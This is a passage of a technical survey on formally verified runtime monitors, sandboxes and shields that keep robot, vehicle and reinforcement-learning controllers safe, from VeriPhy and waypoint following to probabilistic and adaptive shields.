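*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of tools of the same name that closes most of these gaps automatically. An engineer supplies a dL model, its safety proof, and an untrusted controller written in any language. VeriPhy generates an executable program that contains the monitors, the steering function and the loop connecting them to the robot, along with proofs that link the machine code to the original theorem.

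### A robot in a corridor

Their example is a robot that drives straight at an obstacle a distance d away, with a top speed of V. In each round, the controller either drives or stops:

drive: ?(d ≥ εV); v := ∗; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)

stop: v := 0

A stopwatch t then restarts, and the distance shrinks at rate v for at most ε seconds:

{d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε}

The safety theorem is that d never becomes negative. A robot that drives at V or less for at most ε seconds covers at most εV, and it may drive only if it has that much room.

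In the model, setting v to 0 stops the robot at once, so there is no braking distance. This is a reasonable approximation for a robot that moves slowly relative to its braking power, but not for a car on a motorway.

ModelPlex derives the controller monitor in the same way as for the tank:

((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

Two other conditions require that ε and V are not negative. The equations at the end require the controller to restart the stopwatch and leave the distance reading unchanged.

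Suppose V is 0.5 m/s and ε is 0.2 s, so εV is 0.1 m. The monitor accepts any speed up to 0.5 m/s when the robot is 0.3 m from the obstacle, but only a stop at 0.08 m. At that distance it rejects even 0.3 m/s, although the robot would travel only 0.06 m before the next check. The condition d ≥ εv⁺ would allow that speed and be equally safe, but the monitor uses the stricter test because the model does.

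### The sandbox loop

Bohrer and colleagues call the generated program a sandbox. It works as follows.

1. Read V, ε and the first sensor values, and check that they satisfy the theorem's starting conditions.
2. Run the untrusted controller to get a proposed speed.
3. Check the proposal with the controller monitor.
4. If the check fails, replace the proposal with the steering function's command, v = 0.
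5. Send the resulting command to the motors.
6. Read the distance and the clock again.
7. Check the new readings with the plant monitor, which is VeriPhy's version of the tank's model monitor.
8. If they pass, store them and go back to step 2.

The safety proof for this loop follows the induction in the basic safety theorem. As part of that proof, VeriPhy requires showing that the steering function's command passes the controller monitor from every state in the invariant, a step designers often skip. This is easy for the corridor robot because its steering function is the model's own "stop" branch, which is always allowed.

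The plant monitor is looser than the tank's. It checks that

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺).

Suppose the robot starts at a distance of 0.3 m, moving at 0.5 m/s, and the next reading comes 0.15 s later. The model predicts a distance of exactly 0.225 m, so a monitor that required an exact match would raise an alarm at 0.224 m. VeriPhy's monitor only checks that the robot has enough room for the remaining 0.05 s of the period, which takes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 m, so a reading of 0.2 m passes.

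The guarantee still holds because the safety proof uses only the inequality, but the engineer gets less warning. If the reading comes at the very end of the period, the monitor checks only that d⁺ is not negative, so someone could push the obstacle most of the way to the robot without setting off the alarm.

If the controller monitor's check fails, the theorem still holds, because the steering function takes over and the proof covers it. If the plant monitor's check fails, the guarantee ends. The sandbox then leaves the loop, reports an error and hands control to the engineer's own code, which may brake or do whatever else seems sensible, but the proof doesn't cover that code.

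VeriPhy can't do better here because the proof that stopping is safe relies on the equation d′ = −v, which implies that a stationary robot keeps its distance from the obstacle. If the distance shrinks while the robot stands still, the obstacle is moving, and the model provides no basis for choosing a command that would help.

A late check also counts as a plant failure, because the monitor includes t⁺ ≤ ε. To prevent unpredictable delays from the language's automatic memory cleanup, the sandbox clears unused memory at the end of every cycle.

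### Real numbers in 32 bits

A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. In ordinary machine arithmetic, adding 1 billion to 2 billion wraps around to roughly −1.3 billion. A monitor that computed its threshold this way could approve a dangerous command because a large number had turned negative.

VeriPhy uses interval arithmetic, as Mitsch and Platzer did for the tank, but its lower and upper bounds are integers instead of floating-point numbers. To add two quantities, the program adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. It does each sum in 64 bits, and if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits, it replaces the result with a special value that represents plus or minus infinity. This can loosen the bounds, but they always contain the true value.

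A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. The threshold of 0.1 m is 100,000 micrometres. If the distance is known to lie between 101,000 and 102,000, the condition d ≥ εV is true. If it is known to lie between 98,000 and 99,000, the condition is false. If it is known only to lie between 98,000 and 103,000, the result is unknown. The sandbox and the plant monitor both treat an unknown result as a failure, and the sandbox stops the robot.

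Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the interval calculation returns "true", the original formula holds for the real values inside the intervals. Rounding and overflow can therefore make the robot stop unnecessarily but can't make it drive when it should stop.

The generated program represents each sensor reading as an interval of zero width, so the proof assumes that the sensors are exact. Wider intervals could also represent sensor error.

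### Three provers and a verified compiler

No single prover could carry out the whole proof, so VeriPhy uses three. KeYmaera X proves that the model is safe, derives the monitors and proves that the sandbox is safe over real numbers, but it has no theory of machine words. Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, already had a formal definition of dL and a library for machine words, so Bohrer and colleagues used it to prove the interval arithmetic correct.

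The last step takes place in HOL4, another general-purpose prover. HOL4 has a compiler for CakeML, a functional programming language, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Bohrer and colleagues wrote the sandbox loop in CakeML and proved that it implements the interval version of the sandbox. The compiler's proof extends this result to the machine code that runs on the ARM or x64 processor.

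Passing results between provers creates a new risk, since a bug in KeYmaera X could produce a false theorem that later provers rely on. KeYmaera X therefore exports each proof as a full record of its steps, and a separate checker rechecks them. Bohrer and colleagues verified this checker in Isabelle/HOL.

The sandbox proofs have about 200,000 steps, and tests on shorter proofs suggested that checking them inside Isabelle/HOL would take days. So the researchers translated the checker into HOL4 by hand and compiled it with CakeML. The compiled version rechecks the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. Unless the error is in arithmetic that the checker assumes is correct, a false safety theorem would now be accepted only if the cores of both KeYmaera X and Isabelle/HOL failed to catch it.

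The final theorem covers only runs in which the plant monitor has not failed and the program has not run out of memory. It also assumes that something eventually stops the loop, as happens with every real robot.

The trusted base still contains quite a lot:

- the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code
- the hand translation between the two provers, and a hand-written parser for the exported proofs
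- the software that decides statements of real arithmetic, whose answers the checker accepts without proof
- the isolation of the sandbox's memory from the untrusted controller
- the functions that connect the sandbox to the outside world

These six connecting functions read the sensors, call the untrusted controller and command the motors, among other things. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify what each should do, but the engineer writes the code, in C for the corridor robot. The specification requires the sensor function to return the true distance. If a faulty driver returns twice the true distance, the robot can hit the wall even though all the theorems remain correct.

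Later research addressed a different weakness. An ordinary logical proof can show that a winning strategy exists without providing one that a computer can carry out. *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic* describes a logic in which every such proof yields a computable strategy. Bohrer and Platzer developed it as a foundation for generating control and monitoring code, and tools built on it support a wider range of models than VeriPhy.

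### Tests on a real robot

The test robot was a GoPiGo3, a small commercial kit built around a Raspberry Pi computer. It had a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the only available sensor driver was written in Python. With ε at 220 milliseconds and V at 25 cm/s, the threshold εV is 5.5 cm.

The hardware did not match the model exactly. Distance readings were off by up to 3 cm, and the robot needed about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. Bohrer and colleagues built the stopping distance into the sensed distance, so that braking looked instantaneous, as in the model. They also kept a margin of about 3 cm for sensor and motor errors. Integers were precise enough because the readings are physically limited. Even in micrometres, the largest distance in the experiment fits in 20 bits.

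The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller drove at a steady speed and stopped in time without triggering the controller monitor. A second, deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The steering function took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The robot followed the obstacle when the researchers moved it away, and stopped before reaching it when they moved it closer.

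The simulations included sensor disturbances and obstacles that attacked the robot. The plant monitor flagged the attacking obstacles and the large disturbances, but not the small ones.

These tests are good evidence that the generated code is fast enough and doesn't stop the robot needlessly, but weaker evidence that the assumptions in the trusted base hold. The laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, and a missed obstacle breaks the assumption of exact sensing but may not trigger either monitor.

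### Following waypoints

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied VeriPhy to a vehicle that, like most, turns, accelerates and brakes rather than driving only in a straight line and stopping instantly.

A planner gives the vehicle a series of waypoints. Each has a position (x, y), a curvature k for the arc that leads there, and a range of permitted speeds on arrival, from vl to vh. The model keeps the vehicle at the origin and moves the waypoint towards it:

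x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a

Here x is the distance ahead, y is the distance to the left, and a is the acceleration, which lies between −B (full braking) and A. On a straight path k is 0, so x shrinks at rate v and y stays the same, much as in the corridor.

No real vehicle follows an arc exactly, so the model widens the path into a strip and the waypoint into a disc of radius w. On a straight path, the vehicle is within the strip if the waypoint is less than w to the left or right of the line straight ahead of it. This tolerance allows for imperfect motors and for differences between the model's physics and the vehicle's.

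The vehicle may exceed vh on the way, as long as it can slow down in time. If it is above the limit on a straight path, the monitor allows an acceleration a only if the distance to the waypoint is at least

vε + aε²/2 + ((v + aε)² − vh²)/2B + w.

The formula adds the distance covered in one control period, the braking distance from the new speed down to vh, and the tolerance. When vh and w are 0 and acceleration is at its maximum, it reduces to the expression CESAR derived for the train.

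For example, a vehicle might approach a 5 m/s waypoint at 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s², a control period of 0.1 s and a tolerance of 1 m. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 9.9 m, holding the speed requires 9.5 m, and full braking requires 8.5 m. At a distance of 9 m, the monitor rejects the first two commands but allows the controller to brake at 3 m/s² instead of the full 5 m/s². On a curve, every term except w grows by a factor of (1 + |k|w)², because the inside of a bend is shorter than the middle. The factor never exceeds 4.

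The safety theorem states that the vehicle's speed is in the permitted range whenever it is within w of the waypoint. The invariant also ensures that the vehicle stays within the strip. Neither property covers obstacles, so avoiding collisions depends on the planner supplying safe waypoints and speed limits. Bohrer and colleagues chose this definition of safety because direct proofs of collision avoidance tend to need restrictive assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move.

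### Proving progress, and braking as the fallback

A vehicle that never moves is safe but useless, so another theorem covers progress. However long the vehicle has been driving, if it is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes it to the waypoint at a permitted speed.

The proof constructs such a sequence. A vehicle that is too slow accelerates fully, one that is too fast brakes fully, and one within the permitted range holds its speed. The gap between the vehicle's speed and the permitted range shrinks until the speed is within the range, and then the squared distance to the waypoint's disc shrinks until the vehicle reaches the disc. The theorem rules out a monitor so strict that the vehicle gets stuck, but it doesn't prove that the untrusted controller will choose the right commands.

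The steering function is full braking. Turning as well might let the vehicle brake less hard, but Bohrer and colleagues preferred to keep it simple. For the upper speed limit, the invariant guarantees that braking comes in time, because it requires enough room to slow down to vh at full braking (8.5 m in the example above). The untrusted controller resumes once the vehicle meets the monitor's conditions again. The vehicle also brakes if the plant monitor fails, but without that guarantee.

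The safety proof took 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X and the progress proof took 589, mostly to simplify statements for the automation, which then carried out about 54,000 and 226,000 steps respectively. Finding the invariants also took human ingenuity. But the theorems hold for every value of A, B, ε and w, so engineers can reuse them for another vehicle of the same general kind by changing those values.

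### How often the monitors fired

The simulated tests used AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more detailed than the model's, with a tolerance of 1 m. A bang-bang controller switched between hard left and hard right. Three PD controllers, which differed in speed, turned more sharply the further the car was off course. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline.

The controller monitor rarely objected. It failed on at most 1.1% of checks for every automatic controller except the fastest PD controller, which reached 4.7% on the course with tight turns. The plant monitor failed much more often:

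| Course | Bang-bang | Slowest PD | Fastest PD | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 36.8% | 8.23% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 18.6% | 3.95% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Clover (wide, fast curves) | did not finish | 66% | 66% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues attribute these failures to the gap between the model and AirSim's physics, to rough steering by the bang-bang controller, and to cars drifting off the planned path at speed on the clover course. They report no safety violations and conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That conclusion is fair for the PD controllers on the first two courses. On the clover course, the plant monitor failed two-thirds of its checks, so the absence of violations there is a simulation result with little support from the proof.

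The cars also averaged 29.5 m/s on that course, so they can hardly have spent two thirds of the drive braking fully. The percentages are better read as a measure of model fit than as a forecast of how a car would drive if the steering function intervened at every failure.

The controller monitor can also raise nuisance alarms. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) used it with a neural network that drove a simulated racing car. On an L-shaped track, the monitor raised alarms even though the car stayed close to the centre line. Some alarms came just after the car passed a waypoint, before the planner supplied the next one. Others came when the car was not pointing at the waypoint, or was correcting a large deviation gently. The monitor was working correctly in all these cases, but its model leaves out wheel slip and counter-steering.

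Lin and colleagues therefore added a second check, which predicts where the car could go over a short period and compares this with the track boundary and any obstacles. If only the waypoint monitor reports a violation, the neural network keeps driving. If the prediction shows a possible collision, a recovery controller steers the car towards a state that passes both checks. On two tracks where the car ran off the road under the network alone, the combined system kept it on the road. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the system finds recovery states by sampling, without a proof that it will always find one.

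Work with a real off-road vehicle exposed the same weakness in the model. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues worked with an autonomous Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. They proved that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and that a safe action is available in every safe state until the vehicle reaches its waypoint. But each action is safe only up to some deadline, which may be arbitrarily short, so the model assumes a controller that can react at any moment.

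The proof took several months of work and was at least four times as large as the 2019 safety proof. In a simple simulation, the neural network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the ModelPlex monitor worked as intended. The real vehicle responded to its controls more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. The researchers retrained the network on a better simulation, and the team testing it found that it followed the planned path more closely than the old controller. The proof was harder to update because it depended on the vehicle changing direction instantly, so the verified safety net was not yet usable on the MRZR.

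## Reinforcement learning: shields computed by solving a game

The safety proof for the waypoint-following vehicle took a lot of manual work, and people had to find its invariant first. If a plant has finitely many states, a computer can do this work by exhaustive calculation. The result is a shield, whose monitor and steering function both come from solving a game against the environment.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller's timing software may be complicated, but it must obey three rules: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before the green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads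 every output and, within the same time step, corrects any that breaks a rule, without halting the controller.

Bloem and colleagues also wanted the shield to change as little as possible. Suppose the farm road has the green and the controller wrongly turns both lights green. The legal outputs were green for the farm road only or red for both roads. The shield shows one of these but keeps track of both possibilities until the controller's later outputs fit only one. After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row, where k is fixed. If a second violation occurs within those steps, the shield stops limiting its changes and only enforces the rules.

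*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the technique to reinforcement learning, where the untrusted component is the learning agent.

### From a rule to a game

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so half of the valve rule reads

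G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

An algorithm turns the rules into an automaton like Schneider's. The automaton's states record the valve's setting and how long the valve has been at that setting. An action that breaks a rule leads to an error state.

This automaton does not describe how water behaves, so the designer supplies a second automaton, called the abstraction, that describes what the environment can do. It specifies that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.

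The game runs the two automata side by side, which gives 602 game states for the tank. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton reaches its error state.

Solving this game took less than a second, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, and any level above 99 litres counts as too full.

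### Computing the winning region

The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It serves as the recoverable set R in the basic safety theorem. The algorithm starts with every state that is not itself a violation and keeps removing states that offer no safe action:

W₀ = all states without a violation

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ with at least one action after which every possible next state is in Wᵢ

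Each pass can only remove states, and there are finitely many of them, so eventually a pass removes none, and the set that remains is W.

In a simple example, a vehicle is at distance d from a wall and has a speed s of 0, 1 or 2. At each step, the agent picks a new speed s′ that differs from s by at most 1. The vehicle then advances s′ units, plus one more if it is moving and slips on the road. It crashes if d falls below 0.

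W₀ contains every state with d ≥ 0. On the first pass, the algorithm keeps all states with speed 0 or 1, because the agent can pick speed 0 and stay where it is. At speed 2 the agent can only slow to 1, which uses up to 2 units. From d = 0 or d = 1 this may end in a crash, so the algorithm removes those two states. From d = 2 at speed 2, the vehicle ends at d = 0 or d = 1 with speed 1, and both states are still in the set. The second pass therefore removes nothing, and W consists of

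- every d ≥ 0 for speeds 0 and 1
- every d ≥ 2 for speed 2.

The shield allows an action if every possible next state is in W. At d = 4 and speed 1, choosing speed 2 may move the vehicle 3 units, leaving it at d = 1 with speed 2. That state is outside W, so the shield rejects the action. At d = 5, the worst case is d = 2 with speed 2, which is in W, so the shield allows it. A monitor that checked only whether the next step could cause a crash would also allow speed 2 at d = 4. After a slip, the vehicle would be one unit from the wall and unable to slow below speed 1, so another slip would make it crash.

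The steering function needs no separate design or proof. The algorithm keeps a state in W only if at least one action there is certain to lead back into W, so the shield can substitute any such action. This provides the verified baseline controller that the original Simplex papers assumed.

The order of moves can change which actions the shield allows. Here the agent commits to a speed before it knows whether the road will slip. In Alshiekh and colleagues' games, the environment moves first, so the agent would know this before choosing. That order would leave W unchanged for the vehicle, but the shield could allow speed 2 at d = 4 on a step without a slip, because the vehicle would certainly end at d = 2.

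### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. At d = 4 and speed 1, the list contains speeds 0 and 1. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The post-shield then takes the first safe one, much as the ModelPlex filter did for the learner at the tank.

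*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) compares pre-shielding and post-shielding in practice. Pre-shielding leaves the final choice with the learner. It is easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, but hard to add to others. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but it can interfere with learning when the agent proposes one action and receives the reward for another.

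The learner can penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. The shield is still needed after training in either case. Penalties discourage unsafe proposals but don't guarantee that they stop, and crediting them with the replacement's reward doesn't discourage them.

Both kinds of shield aim for minimal interference, which means blocking an action only when they must. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this in the sense that, whenever their shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action would create a real chance of a violation that no later choice could rule out. For speed 2 at d = 4, that is any environment in which the road can slip twice in a row.

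The blocked action may still be harmless in the actual environment. If the real road never slips twice in a row, the shield rejects speed 2 at d = 4 unnecessarily. The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction, so a designer who wants a more permissive shield has to supply a more precise abstraction.

### What shielding does to learning

Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first experiments, published in 2018, on small simulated problems. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only one learner found the best route. It was shielded, ranked three actions at a time, and received no penalties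 for actions the shield rejected.

A simulated car that learned to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It enforced the rules without changing the score. These experiments showed that shields could work with learners, including neural networks. However, the grid worlds had exact abstractions and the *Seaquest* shield read its inputs directly from the simulator, while a robot rarely has an exact abstraction or direct access to the state of its environment.

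A shield does not stop a learner from converging if the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule and the learner can see the shield's internal state when that state matters. Learning theory usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. An MDP combined with such a shield is another MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs in general also converges on this one.

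The best policy under a shield may still earn less reward than the best policy without one, and a restrictive shield can slow exploration. Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a simulated delivery drone. In one task, the drone had to avoid a second drone, and the shield was computed as if the second drone were trying to hit it. The shielded learner never collided and reached a good policy in a fraction of the time, because it did not have to learn how to avoid the other drone. In another task, with gusty wind between buildings, a shield that permitted no risk forced the drone to take a long detour and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster than with no shield.

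Good performance does not reliably indicate safety in such tasks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a grid world with slippery ground next to lava, an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times.

### What the abstraction has to cover

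The safety proof holds in the real environment only if the abstraction allows every sequence of observations and actions that can occur there. Allowing extra sequences only makes the shield stricter.

Suppose ice can add 2 units to the vehicle's movement instead of 1. The shield, which was computed correctly for a road without ice, still allows speed 2 at d = 5 and speed 1, so the vehicle may advance 4 units to d = 1. It is then outside W, and an ordinary slip on the next step is enough to cause a crash.

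If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts it as a win for the agent, so the algorithm never computes what the agent should do next. A shield can at most detect the mismatch, as the model monitor did in the tank example for derived monitors. Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise designers to add a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available, for states outside the winning region.

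The abstraction can omit whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination or the rewards. For a non-probabilistic shield, it needs to specify which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield also needs correct observations. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but can't make a vision system recognise an obstacle.

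### How the cost grows

Solving the game takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, which grows exponentially with the number of things it describes. With distances from 0 to 100, the vehicle has 303 states. Two such vehicles have about 92,000 joint states, three have 28 million and four have 8.4 billion. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states and warn that real applications may need far more.

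The most effective remedy is to omit irrelevant features. Another is to postpone the analysis until the agent is running. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes online shielding, which analyses only the next few steps from the agent's current position, between one decision and the next. This avoids a huge table of precomputed answers, but the analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time. Online shielding therefore suits systems that can safely pause, which a moving vehicle cannot do.

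The finished shield can also be too large to inspect. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that generates decision trees to explain why the shield allows some actions in a situation and forbids others. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields.

### Continuous states

A vehicle's distance can take any real value, so no algorithm can list every possible distance. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents a tool that divides the state space into a grid of rectangular cells and solves the game on the cells. A cell is safe if it contains no violation and some action leads only to safe cells from every point inside it. The paper's theorem states that a shield for the grid is also a shield for the continuous system if the grid includes every transition that can occur between cells.

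Coarse cells make the shield stricter. Suppose the vehicle's distance d is continuous and each cell is 2 units wide. At d = 5.5 and speed 1, picking speed 2 is safe, because the vehicle ends at 2.5 or more. But the shield receives only the cell, which covers distances from 4 to 6. From d = 4 the same choice could end at d = 1, so the shield rejects speed 2 for the whole cell. Halving the width would solve this, but in a system with six continuous variables, halving every width multiplies the number of cells by 64.

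The tool also weakens the theorem's guarantee in practice, because it can miss transitions between cells. Finding every transition is undecidable for the general class of systems it accepts, so Uppaal Coshy simulates the system from sample points in each cell and records where they end up. If the road slips once in a hundred steps and no simulated run includes a slip, the tool wrongly marks speed 2 as safe at d = 4. More samples make such errors less likely but do not rule them out. Users can check the finished shield with statistical tests, but its safety still does not follow from the theorem. Monitors derived from proofs about differential equations avoid this weakness but require the manual work described earlier.

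A shield must also have a safe action available in every situation, a property called realizability. This is harder to establish when the actions are continuous too. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) proves that realizability can be checked even for rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on driving in loops.

### Rules over numbers

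Ordinary temporal logic works with statements that are true or false, such as "the valve is open". Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend shields to rules that compare numbers. In their small example, the environment supplies an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y, under two rules:

- if x < 10, the next y must be greater than 9
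- if x ≥ 10, the current y must be at most x.

Although x can take infinitely many values, they fall into only three cases: x below 9, x equal to 9, and x of 10 or more. For all values within a case, the agent can make the same combinations of the comparisons true. The method finds such cases automatically, replaces the numbers with true-or-false variables that represent the cases, and solves an ordinary finite game. At runtime, it translates the answer back into a number.

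If the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16, 11, the first four answers are legal and the shield passes them through unchanged. At the fifth step, the previous input of 5 requires y > 9 and the current input of 10 requires y ≤ 10, so the only legal answer is 10. The shield substitutes it for 11.

A small change to the rules can make a shield impossible. If the second rule required y to be strictly less than x, no integer would satisfy the rules after an input of 5 followed by 10, because it would have to be greater than 9 and less than 10. The environment could always force a violation, so the winning region would be empty and no shield would exist. When there are many rules, a designer may have trouble seeing which ones conflict. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses this problem by explaining why a set of rules has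 no shield.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield treats a one-in-a-billion accident the same as a certain one. No classical shield exists for environments where every action carries a small risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced shields that use the probabilities in a Markov decision process (MDP) and block an action only if it is too risky.

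The usual calculation looks h steps ahead and assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action. Let P₀ be 1 for states with a violation and 0 for all others. A violation keeps the value 1, and for other states

Pₕ(q, a) = the average of Pₕ₋₁(q′) over the possible next states q′, weighted by their probabilities

Pₕ(q) = the smallest Pₕ(q, a) over all actions a.

The shield allows action a in state q if Pₕ(q, a) is at most some limit. In many systems the horizon h has to be finite, because even a tiny risk at each step makes failure certain over unlimited time.

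Suppose the road slips with probability 0.1 at each step in which the vehicle moves. If the vehicle is at d = 4 with speed 1 and picks speed 2, it crashes only if the road slips on both this step and the next, which has probability 0.01. At d = 3, the same choice has a crash probability of 0.19. A shield that limits the crash probability to 0.05 would allow speed 2 at d = 4 and reject it at d = 3.

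Such a shield does not track the risks an agent has already taken, and this breaks the guarantee. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent can take a gamble at each of four steps, with a 10% chance of disaster each time and an overall limit of 10%. The shield allows every gamble because, at each step, the risk from then on is within the limit if the agent plays safe afterwards. An agent that takes all four gambles has about a 34% chance of disaster.

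Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can fully solve this problem. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which every shield that keeps all agents within the limit also interferes with some safe agent.

With a risk limit of 50%, the proof amounts to an example in which a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a 50% risk, so the shield must not interfere with it. An agent that would take the fatal action in both has a 100% risk, so the shield must stop it in at least one room. But when an agent is about to take the fatal action in the first room, the shield can't determine which of the two agents it is dealing with, because that depends on what the agent would have done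 in the other room.

The desired properties cannot all hold at once, and Heck and colleagues keep safety. Their shields are "saturated", meaning they could not allow any more behaviour without exceeding the limit, or approach saturation. In the example, a saturated shield could permit the fatal action in the first room and forbid it in the second. The online version starts as a very strict shield and records what the agent tries to do. After each episode, it adds those choices to the permitted set if the worst agent that the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. It must wait until the episode ends, because updating immediately would permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent had reached, making the total risk 100%.

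The gain in permissiveness can be large. In a small corridor with slippery cells, a reward-seeking agent had a 12.5% risk without a shield, which was within the 20% limit. The classical shield allowed only 2% of its actions, while the online shield allowed about 94% and a version built from recorded runs allowed about 97%. On a power-management problem with a 1% limit, an older type of probabilistic shield, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, left the agent with a 47.9% risk, the same as with no shield.

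These shields need a lot of data about what the agent tends to do. In a drone-delivery task, they were no more permissive than the classical shield for an agent that chose at random. The new shields also require the MDP's probabilities to be known exactly. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, le Court et al. (2025) make the same assumption about the safety-relevant part of the MDP. They obtain a strict guarantee, during both training and testing, by adding information to the state and restricting the agent's actions.

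### Adaptive shields

In most reinforcement learning problems, nobody knows the probabilities in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. In the vehicle example, the designer knows that the vehicle can slip on the road but not how often. The system estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience during training and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

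Each estimate is a range. If the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it. The robust shield is more cautious, but it can permanently block safe actions. At first the system has no data, so the robust shield treats every action as dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent never tries it and never collects the data that could show it to be safe.

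Brorholt and colleagues avoid the trap by letting the agent ignore the shield with a probability of 5% at each step and take a random action from the full set, including blocked ones. This gives up any strict guarantee during training. The default method for estimating the ranges has no statistical guarantee either. A stricter method does, but it needs more data and sometimes failed to produce ranges narrow enough to use.

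The researchers tested the system in five simulated environments, with 100 runs for each configuration. In one of them, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in:

| Shield | Reward of final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, updated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
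| Adaptive, updated every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

Frequent updates made the agent safer here but less successful. In another environment, where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. Robust shields weren't always the safest either. When an aircraft had to avoid another one, the agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives were unfamiliar.

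The horizon mattered even more in an environment with a choice of two 100-step roads. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, while with 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. A designer who didn't know the length of the road could easily have chosen a horizon that was too short.

Each update also changes the environment the agent experiences, so the argument that shielded learners converge no longer applies directly. In three of the five environments, rewards dropped temporarily after updates while the agent adjusted to its new shield.

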